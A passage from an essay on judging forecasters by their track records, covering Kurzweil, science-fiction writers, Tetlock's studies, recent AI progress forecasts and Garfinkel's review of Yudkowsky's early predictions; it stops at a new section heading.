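Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, which suggested that he made poor use of feedback. They concluded that people should pay more attention to his model than to his judgement, and added that experts are often better at building models than at making predictions themselves.

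They used "the model" to mean only the claim that computing power and similar measures would keep growing exponentially. Kurzweil also proposed a much wider "law of accelerating returns" that covers the evolution of life as well as technology. They judged this wider law almost certainly wrong. For example, a few more meteor impacts could have delayed evolution by millions of years, so its timing can't follow a fixed schedule.

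The advice is sensible, but the score of 42% can't establish it. Nearly every prediction combined a trend in computing with a guess about what people would do with the computers, so each result is evidence about both. To separate them, a grader would have to score predictions about computing power apart from predictions about daily life. A few cases suggest that the predictions about computing power would score better. Kurzweil expected a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one to start in 2012. He also expected people to create most text by speaking and to read most books on screens by 2009, and neither prediction was close. The futurist Patrick Dixon similarly saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005.

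A forecaster's model also depends on judgement. Luu shows that Kurzweil based his forecast about ageing on the claim that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, when it was rising by about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Kurzweil also expected the exponential growth rate of computing to keep increasing. Engineers already knew in the late 1990s that shrinking chip components would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed, and universities taught this to undergraduates. Anyone who follows Armstrong and colleagues' advice should therefore take the trend from the original data, not from Kurzweil's account of it.

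### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kurzweil is famous partly for his correct predictions, so his record is weak evidence of how well thoughtful people predict in general. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid that problem. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can foresee events so far ahead. He writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that he asked Arb Research to grade the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, and they are famous for their stories rather than the accuracy of their predictions.

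The study followed most of the procedure above. In about eight weeks, Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and none of their fiction. It extracted hundreds of predictions, paid contractors to score them, and offered critics $5 for each spreadsheet cell they got corrected. It also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction rated 1 was already general knowledge, a 2 was the expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but followed an existing trend, a 4 went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and a 5 had no trend to go on. Karnofsky looked only at predictions reaching at least 30 years ahead.

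Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky found Asimov's hits the most impressive. Asimov made only one clear error among the predictions that met Karnofsky's strictest criteria, which included a difficulty rating of at least 4. Many of Heinlein's hits were safe predictions that something would not happen, such as time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would conquer it, so someone could make him look wise or foolish by quoting only one of the two.

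Karnofsky concluded that the record looked "fine". He called the three writers mediocre as a group but not hopeless, and argued that forecasters who weigh evidence and state probabilities should do better. He admitted that he had no benchmark for what counts as fine and had to judge by how hard the predictions seemed. The difficulty ratings partly make up for the missing benchmark, but they are opinions too. After Karnofsky had drafted his post, Arb lowered the rating of one of Clarke's predictions to a 3, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

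Luu thinks Karnofsky was far too generous. Arb sorted its results into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky's percentages leave out the last group. If 40 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, that method gives 50%, whereas counting near misses as misses gives 40%. Luu also would not call some of the hits predictions. One was a series of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport. Another said that the computer's ability to foster creativity "may well" find its fullest use, and a third said that the effects of pollution would become more apparent.

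Luu is right about those examples, which break the rule against grading claims that can't fail. But he grants that the three writers still do significantly better than the futurists he graded himself, even with near misses counted against them. So "fine" is a defensible answer to people who think long-range prediction is hopeless, but it is weak support for trusting any particular forecast about AI, because a hit rate on loosely worded claims does not carry over to precise ones.

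None of the three writers gave probabilities, so we can't tell from their hit rates whether they were overconfident. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came closer to stating theirs. Their book *The Year 2000* (1967) listed 100 innovations as very likely by that year, and they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. In 2002 the researcher Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list, and about 45% of the forecasts passed, which was close to Asimov's hit rate and about half what Kahn and Wiener had led readers to expect. They had also listed 25 "less likely" innovations and given them chances of up to about 83%, so they must have put the first hundred higher still. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) considered weaker readings of their claim but concluded that they were hugely overconfident.

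### The methods behind good and bad records

Luu wanted to know which methods produce accurate forecasts, so he graded other futurists on Wikipedia's list. Those whose predictions were definite enough to score did badly. Dixon got 10% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. These futurists tended to know little about the particular subject and to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to everything. They also kept using methods that had failed. Pessimists did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

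Since nobody on the list had done well, Luu picked some better forecasters from memory. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 on predictions he made in 2004, and Luu thought the general vision in Microsoft executives' memos of the 1990s was very accurate. These people knew their subject in depth and were hard on their own mistakes, and Yegge complained that readers had graded him too kindly.

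This is a plausible account of good forecasting, but the evidence for it is weak. Luu chose the successful forecasters because he remembered them as successful, and he acknowledges the risk of bias. Yegge mostly predicted five to ten years ahead, while many of the futurists' predictions reached further. Nine predictions are also far too few by the earlier sample-size calculation. Deep knowledge is not enough to make someone a good forecaster. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft after Bill Gates, said that the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share.

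The economist Bryan Caplan has the best score in Luu's review, and reports winning 23 bets out of 23. He mostly waits for someone to say something extreme and then bets against it. He was lucky at least once, when he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left a month after the deadline. His record is a good reason to believe him when he bets against an extreme claim, but someone who bets this way will almost never be the first to warn of a big change.

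### Whether early AI researchers were too optimistic as a group

Selection effects also distort judgments about whole professions. Simon's chess prediction appears in many accounts of how AI researchers always promise too much. To test that claim, a judge needs predictions from ordinary researchers as well as famous ones.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, sponsored a search of the online literature that found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Armstrong and colleagues analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. This was equally true of experts, non-experts and people whose dates had already passed.

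Experts and non-experts chose similar dates, so expertise made no visible difference to the dates people chose. If experts had known something useful about the timing, their dates should have clustered more closely than other people's. The similarity does not prove that experts were as inaccurate as everyone else, because the deadlines for many of the predictions had not arrived.

Muehlhauser doubts that the collection represents AI researchers well. He sorted 65 forecasts from a collection based on the same search and found that about 70% came from three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. A co-founder of MIRI belonged to the futurist circle, so its forecasts were easy for the searchers to find. Searchers with other contacts might have found quite different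 forecasts.

Muehlhauser also asked whether the founders of the field were as over-optimistic as the famous quotations suggest. Some were, including Minsky, who wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would start a runaway improvement in technology by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994. But most early publications on AI made no such forecast, and Muehlhauser suspects that skeptics had less reason to write one.

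The skeptics he found were established figures. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky urged John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more hopeful about machines. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

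The closest thing to an unselected sample is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first group was clearly wrong by 1992, but it was a minority, so most researchers in 1972 did not share the timetable that Simon and Minsky had made famous. The same scientists might have answered differently in 1960, because the survey came near the end of the most optimistic period, when early disappointments may already have made some people more cautious.

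## Checking whether past accuracy predicts later accuracy

A forecaster's record helps you judge their next prediction only if accuracy lasts. If accuracy were all luck, last year's best forecaster would do no better than anyone else this year, and even a terrible miss would be no reason to expect another. Psychologists have tested whether accuracy lasts by scoring the same people on hundreds of questions. On questions about the next few months, people who start out ahead mostly stay ahead. There is much less evidence about questions that take decades to settle.

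### Tetlock's study of political experts

Tetlock's list of excuses for failed forecasts came from his study of political experts, which began in the 1980s and ran for almost 20 years. The 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the number of forecasts at 28,000, and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts it at more than 82,000. Both figures may be right, because the experts gave a probability for each possible outcome, typically three per question, and the larger figure may count each probability as a forecast.

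According to Collins, one question in *Expert Political Judgment* was whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election. Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and on *discrimination*, which is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning has no discrimination.

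The average expert barely beat a person who gives each of the three outcomes an equal chance. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) add in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* that the average expert did slightly worse than a rule that always predicts more of the same. The experts did beat a group of undergraduates, but experts with more years of experience were no more accurate than the rest, and experts did no better in their own field than outside it. Simon's Nobel prize would therefore have been a poor reason to trust the dates in his predictions.

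The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that things they were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. The invented overconfident forecaster in the earlier calculations was right 60% of the time, so using Tetlock's figure lowers the likelihood ratio for a miss at 90% confidence from 4 to 3.

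The better experts differed from the worse ones in their style of thinking. Tetlock called the two styles *hedgehog* and *fox*, after an old Greek saying. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere and often call events certain or impossible, while foxes draw on many sources and more readily say "maybe". The hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. The foxes beat random guessing and sometimes beat the rule that predicts more of the same, though not by much. Formal statistical models did better than either group.

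Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a review of Tetlock's book, which says that the experts journalists quoted most often were the least reliable. Tetlock blames the way the media choose their guests. Someone who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia makes better television than someone who thinks things will probably go on as before. If producers choose people for their confidence, a pundit's fame is a reason to suspect overconfidence even before any of their predictions have failed.

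### How far the best forecasters stayed ahead

Tetlock's experts answered questions in isolation and had little reason to practise. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament with far more feedback, in which five teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and showed them their Brier scores as questions closed. Each year it gave the top 2% the title *superforecaster*.

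Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers who took part in both of the first two years. The 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, stayed open for an average of 109 days. The researchers ranked the volunteers after the first 25 questions closed, when a typical volunteer had attempted only 15 of them. They then followed the 100 best and 100 worst through the other 174 questions. The early leaders stayed ahead for the full two years, by an average of about half a standard deviation. Volunteers who did well on one region of the world or one format of question also tended to do well on others.

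The leaders kept only part of their lead. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo 2019) gives the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next as 0.65. Someone who beats the average by one standard deviation this year should therefore beat it by about 0.65 standard deviations next year. This shrinkage, called *regression to the mean*, happens because an unusually good score usually includes some good luck, which doesn't repeat. Unusually bad scores usually include some bad luck, so they also move towards the average.

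About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that as a group they did not regress to the mean for two years in a row. If scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.65, only about 27% of the top 2% would be expected to reach the top 2% again. But the project had put its superforecasters into elite teams, and Mellers and colleagues found that volunteers randomly assigned to ordinary teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. Some of the superforecasters' later success probably came from their teammates, so 0.65 is a better guide to how much of a lead someone will keep without such help.

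Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the project's volunteers who worked alone. They split each person's questions at random into two halves of about 56 and found that accuracy on the two halves had a correlation of 0.75. That means about three quarters of a lead over 56 questions reflects skill and the rest is luck. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how reliable a longer or shorter test would be, extends the result to records of any length:

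share of a lead (or deficit) that should last = n / (n + 19)

| Questions in the record | Share that should last |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 25 | 57% |
| 56 | 75% |
| 100 | 84% |

The formula in effect adds nineteen average results to everyone's record, much like the imaginary hits and misses in the beta-binomial model. If the questions are independent and about as hard as the tournament's, then one ordinary miss should hardly change your opinion of a forecaster. But if someone scores below average over a hundred questions, most of that gap will persist on later ones.

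### What else predicts accuracy

You will often have to judge people who have no long record. Mellers and colleagues measured how well other facts about their volunteers predicted accuracy. In the table, a higher correlation means that the trait went with better forecasts:

| Trait or behaviour | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Time spent thinking before a forecast | 0.30 |
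| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Intelligence | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| An hour's training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Calling oneself a fox, not a hedgehog | 0.09 |

The last correlation is small enough that it could be due to chance, which is surprising given Tetlock's earlier results. But the volunteers rated themselves on a single question, while Tetlock used a longer questionnaire, and a person's claim to be a fox is almost no evidence that they are one.

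The best predictor was how often people revised their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that the average volunteer in their sample made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points at each revision, while superforecasters made about five and moved by 11 points. Volunteers who made frequent, small changes were the most accurate, and those who made rare, large ones the least. Re-entering the same forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

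Forecasters who revised often were no better than others on their first forecasts, but they became more accurate than others later by keeping up with the news. Those who revised in small steps were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct.

Small revisions are therefore mostly a sign of a good first forecast, and deliberately making smaller revisions would not make you more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues checked this by recalculating everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been larger or smaller. Making the revisions 20–30% larger would have improved the final scores by only 0.3%, so on average people had reacted slightly too little.

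Tetlock's experts changed their minds far too little when outcomes surprised them. Before learning an outcome, they had said how likely it would be if their own view was right and how likely if a rival view was right, so Tetlock could calculate how much a surprise should change their confidence. According to Collins, the foxes made 59% of the change they should have and the hedgehogs 19%. If the surprise should have cut someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have ended at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. In some exercises, the hedgehogs changed their confidence in the wrong direction.

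Some experimental evidence also suggests that people can learn good habits of revision. The project gave about half of its volunteers, chosen at random, an hour of training in probability. Scientific American reports that the trained volunteers then revised their forecasts in smaller, more frequent steps and became more accurate.

### Judging how someone reacts to a miss

These results suggest looking at what a forecaster did before the deadline as well as after it. Suppose two people in 1957 both say there is a 90% chance of a computer chess champion within ten years. One repeats 90% until the end. The other sees how badly the programs play and drops to 70% after three years, 30% after six and 5% after eight. Both made the same failed prediction, but if you score them for every day of the decade, as the Good Judgment Project scored its volunteers, the first gets 0.81 and the second gets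 0.41, where lower is better.

After the deadline, readers can check whether, and by how much, the forecaster has changed other forecasts that rested on the same belief. Changing nothing is a bad sign unless the forecaster can show that the error was confined to the failed prediction. A large change isn't necessarily a good sign either. In the tournament, large, rare revisions went with poor accuracy, and switching from certainty that machines will soon do everything to certainty that they never will is a revision of that kind. A large change is right when the evidence supports one of that size, as when the chess result should have cut confidence in the music forecast from 72% to 45%.

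It also helps if the forecaster reports the old forecast accurately, because people who misremember a miss as a near hit will see no reason to revise anything. Many of Tetlock's experts later claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had, and foxes did this less than hedgehogs.

Past accuracy should still count for more than how well a forecaster revises predictions. In Atanasov and colleagues' statistical model, past accuracy was more than four times as strong a predictor as any measure of revision. Frequent revision is partly a sign of effort, and people could easily fake it if they knew that judges rewarded it. It is also of little use for judging authors who publish one book of predictions every ten years, because nobody can see whether they changed their minds in between.

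### AI forecasts from 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes. They also answered shorter-range questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the superforecasters with the specialists.

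Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, in mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had also given odds on. That happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

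| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the four AI results | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The forecasts behind the four AI results probably all depended on the same belief about how fast language models would improve. Counted as a single result, the four favour the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by only about 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

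On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. The specialists expected more progress in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about hydrogen and carbon capture. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat extending current trends.

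The superforecasters had earned their title on questions about world politics, where the safest answer is often that things will stay as they are. Expecting little change would have helped their accuracy on carbon capture and hurt it on AI. Their record was evidence of skill, but it did not show that they could tell which technologies would progress quickly.

### AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and the research group Epoch AI reviewed the results. The participants came mostly through the site's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were probably more excited about AI than almost any other group.

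| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
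| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were easier than they look because some participants knew when they answered that OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score to 24% on FrontierMath and about 72% on SWE-bench Verified. Even so, predicting five benchmarks a year ahead with no error larger than 20 points was a good performance.

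The revenue forecast was the worst miss. The starting figure was out of date, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even from that level, the doubling or tripling that many participants expected within a year would have brought revenue to at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew to almost five times its starting level.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks some participants expected companies to avoid reporting dangerous abilities, which would help explain why the forecasts were too low on both Cybench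 and weapons. If so, both misses came partly from the same assumption, which was about companies' behaviour rather than what AI could do.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The publishers grade themselves, which proved unreliable in Kurzweil's case, but they never change the original wording and they explain each verdict, so readers can check the grades.

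The yearly scores give no reason to think that the forecasters have become better or worse, or that AI has become harder to predict. In the latest batch, made in 2025 and graded in 2026, two of the ten predictions were full hits and five were partial. Counting each partial hit as half, the score was 45%, compared with 60% for each of the previous two batches. But with only eight or nine predictions a year, luck alone would give the yearly scores a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The eight yearly scores range from 44% to 75%, with a standard deviation of about 11 points.

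Many of the wrong predictions expected events too soon. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. The report scored 75% on predictions about industry, which covered what AI companies would build and sell, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. Those last two topics had only four predictions each, so the gap could easily be luck.

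### Why neither rule about optimism works

The failed predictions of the 1950s and 1960s gave AI researchers a reputation for expecting too much too soon. If you had lowered every forecast in the 2025 survey table for that reason, you would have improved the ones for SWE-bench Verified and public concern but made the other five worse, including the two that were nearly right.

The opposite rule is that people always underestimate AI. It fits the 2022 tournament well, and someone who learned it there might have raised every forecast in the 2025 survey. That would have improved the forecasts for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. A large increase would also have made the two accurate forecasts worse. Applying the rule to Kurzweil's predictions about daily life in 2009 would have made them even less accurate.

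Both rules treat "AI forecasters" as one group that makes one kind of mistake, but the forecasters differ, and so do the quantities they predict. The superforecasters of 2022 were generalists with little reason to expect fast progress, while most of the people who answered the AI Digest survey followed the field closely. A benchmark score usually has a trend that anyone can extend, whereas public concern depends on what else people are worried about, and an acquisition depends on a few executives and regulators. Even the 2025 forecasts of real-world effects erred in different directions, far too low for revenue and too high for public concern.

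A narrower correction can still help. If a group has repeatedly underestimated revenue, you have some reason to raise its next revenue forecast. But you can infer very little from that record about whether to raise its unemployment forecast.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range questions

Most of the evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from questions that closed within a year. Over a few months, a forecaster can do well by following the news, knowing how often similar events happen and remembering that most things don't change. Over thirty years, following the news helps much less, and a small error about the rate of change builds into a large one. Long-range forecasters also get almost no feedback, while the tournament's volunteers got it constantly.

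Some forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of questions. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises Tetlock's book as finding that the experts who did better on short-range questions also did better on long-range ones and on subjects outside their field. But Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", and when everyone is close to chance, even the best forecaster has little advantage.

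Slow-moving subjects may be easier to forecast. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on every subject, so knowledge of a field can sometimes improve forecasts even over decades.

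Older long-range forecasts can't supply the missing evidence, because many are too vague to score. Even precise ones may lack a probability or a margin of error. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Whether that counts as accurate depends on how close the forecasters expected to be.

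The 2022 tournament was partly meant to test whether short-range accuracy could settle long-range disputes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly changed either side's views. Once the first 38 questions had outcomes, the institute compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100 and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

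The more accurate forecasters did not lean towards either side, so you can't settle the dispute by asking what they think. Short-range accuracy may still predict accuracy on long-range questions, since nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right. Thirty-eight questions are also a rather noisy measure of skill, particularly when several depend on the same trend, and noise pushes correlations towards zero.

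In the survey for 2025, Epoch AI similarly found that people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. One reason may be that the two sides agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about what the scores mean. A person can expect an AI to pass every test in software and mathematics and still think that replacing most workers will take decades, a view that next year's scores can't disprove.

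Questions that close in 2030 will be somewhat more useful. For one of these, forecasters in the 2022 tournament estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote a well-known book on superintelligence, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The likelihood ratio will be 9 in the specialists' favour if it happens, but only 99/91, or about 1.1, in the superforecasters' favour if it doesn't, which is almost no evidence.

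## Deciding whether old misses bear on a new claim

A track record shows how reliable someone was on the questions it covers. A new claim may concern a different subject, and the person may have changed since. An old miss should therefore lower trust in a new claim only if there is some reason to think that the fault behind the miss also affects the new claim.

### Tests of relevance

The obvious test is whether the old misses and the new claim are about the same subject. A surgeon's wrong prediction about an election is no reason to distrust her opinion of your knee. The time horizon matters too, because someone who can't predict whether it will rain on Saturday may still know that July will be warmer than January.

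Method often matters more than subject, because a faulty way of reasoning can spoil claims about anything. That was Papert's complaint about Dreyfus.

Claims about the same subject can still involve different kinds of questions. An engineer who promised to finish a bridge by spring and missed the date may still be right about how much weight it will carry.

The direction of past errors also matters. If a builder's kitchens always cost more than she estimates, you can expect the next one she says will be cheap to cost more too. But if she warns that your kitchen will be unusually expensive, her past errors give you no reason to think it will cost less than she says.

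People also change, and someone who made a prediction at twenty after a few months' reading may know far more at forty. Experience alone is weak evidence of improvement, though, since Tetlock's most experienced experts were no more accurate than the rest. Improvement is more likely if the forecaster has worked out what went wrong and corrected it, and most likely if their later forecasts don't repeat the mistake.

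All these tests help to estimate one number, the chance that the old fault is still there and would affect the new claim. Take the stranger from the earlier calculations, whose miss at 90% confidence raised the probability of overconfidence from 50% to 80%. Suppose the miss is twenty years old, and call the chance that the stranger's habits have stayed the same *s*. If they have changed, the miss tells you nothing about the stranger today and you are back at 50%:

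probability of overconfidence now = s × 80% + (1 − s) × 50%

| Chance that the habits are the same (s) | Probability of overconfidence now | Chance that the next 90% claim comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 66% |
| 50% | 65% | 70.5% |
| 20% | 56% | 73% |
| 0% | 50% | 75% |

People arguing about an old miss tend to defend the top row or the bottom one, but most cases belong somewhere in between.

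### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

The fullest public dispute of this kind concerns Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He and Bostrom did more than anyone to popularise the fear that an AI whose goals conflict with ours could kill everyone. In an April 2022 essay, Yudkowsky treated this outcome as almost certain and urged people to "die with dignity", by which he meant doing whatever would most improve humanity's slim chance of survival.

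Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many readers were alarmed mainly because they trusted Yudkowsky. That June, he argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) that they should not defer to Yudkowsky about the size of the risk more than to any other smart person who has thought about it for a long time. His conclusion was limited, and he still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He also noted that Yudkowsky does not ask for deference, and put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind within the century at a few percent, which he called extremely high.

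He gave six examples and graded them by how clearly Yudkowsky had been wrong:

| Period | What Yudkowsky did, according to Garfinkel | Garfinkel's label |
|---|---|---|
| Until at least 1999 | Expected nanotechnology by 2010, and human extinction as the likely result | Fairly clear-cut |
| 2001 | Expected his own small team to build an AI surpassing humans by about 2010 | Fairly clear-cut |
| 2008 | Argued that a few people with little computing power could suddenly create a world-changing AI | Somewhat disputable |
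| Early 2010s | Treated incomplete arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive | Somewhat disputable |
| Mid-2010s | Relied on theorems about consistent choice to predict how advanced AI would behave | Somewhat disputable |
| Up to 2022 | Did not publicly take this record into account | "Somewhat meta" |

Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thought the selection fair because Yudkowsky had devoted admirers and often drew attention to his own successes. He also admitted that he had not fully read some of the works he criticised, and he saw about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something.

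Because Garfinkel selected misses, his list can refute the claim that Yudkowsky is hardly ever wrong, but it can't show that Yudkowsky is wrong more often than other people. One critic of the essay was confident they could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement most of the essay's readers belonged to. Nobody can check that without searching those people's writings for misses just as thoroughly.

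In reflections he added after the discussion, Garfinkel said that reading old papers and mailing lists had given him the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He chose the examples that came to mind first, then dropped the claim of a pattern because he was not sure he could defend it. He wished he had told readers this at the start.

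Another commenter thought it significant that Garfinkel had gone back more than fifteen years for good examples. Someone else replied that the significance depends on how many checkable predictions Yudkowsky has made since. He has called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", so he may have made few predictions with dates.

### The two clear-cut misses

Yudkowsky began his essay on nanotechnology at about seventeen and last revised it at about twenty. He guessed that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He also wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" of a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet, and hoped that superintelligent AI would come first.

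The nanotechnology prediction has failed only on its date. Nobody had built such machines by 2010, so we still don't know whether people would use them to destroy the world. A MIRI employee who replied to Garfinkel argued that the case is better evidence that Yudkowsky expects technology too soon than that he exaggerates its dangers, which seems right. His 2022 view also had two parts, that very powerful AI is coming and that it will kill people. The nanotechnology miss bears directly on the first part, but on the second only as a sign of general overconfidence.

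Eric Drexler, the leading authority on nanotechnology, was predicting 2013 or 2015 at the time, so Yudkowsky's error was only slightly larger than Drexler's. The MIRI employee mentioned this but added that trusting someone else who was wrong is not, in general, an excuse.

One commenter doubted that anyone should count the absence of extinction against a forecaster, since nobody would be alive to observe an extinction. Another replied with a story in which terrorists have tied you up beside a friend, who is 99% sure that a device across the room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If he is right, the chance of surviving ten minutes is 1 in 1,024. After ten minutes without an explosion, the odds that he is right have fallen from 99:1 to 99:1,024, a probability of about 9%, and you should be slower to believe him if he suspects that the light fixture is a bomb too. The objection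 hardly affects predictions about nanotechnology, because anyone can check that the predicted machines do not exist.

The other clear miss concerns AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his institute's program to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The passage called this only a guess, so it should not count as a miss at 90% confidence. But 2020 has passed, and the institute never came close. According to Garfinkel, in 2005 Yudkowsky still seemed to think that a very small team could succeed with a later version of his theory. The MIRI employee, who defended him on most points, called the expectation that the institute's first idea would work "very dumb".

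Both misses date from the same few years and reflect the same belief that a transformative technology was about ten years away. If their correlation was 0.5, they count as 1.3 independent misses. In his reflections, Garfinkel returned to the idea that Yudkowsky had been overconfident at each stage of his career. A commenter fairly objected that the two strongest examples come from a single early stage.

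### The 2008 debate

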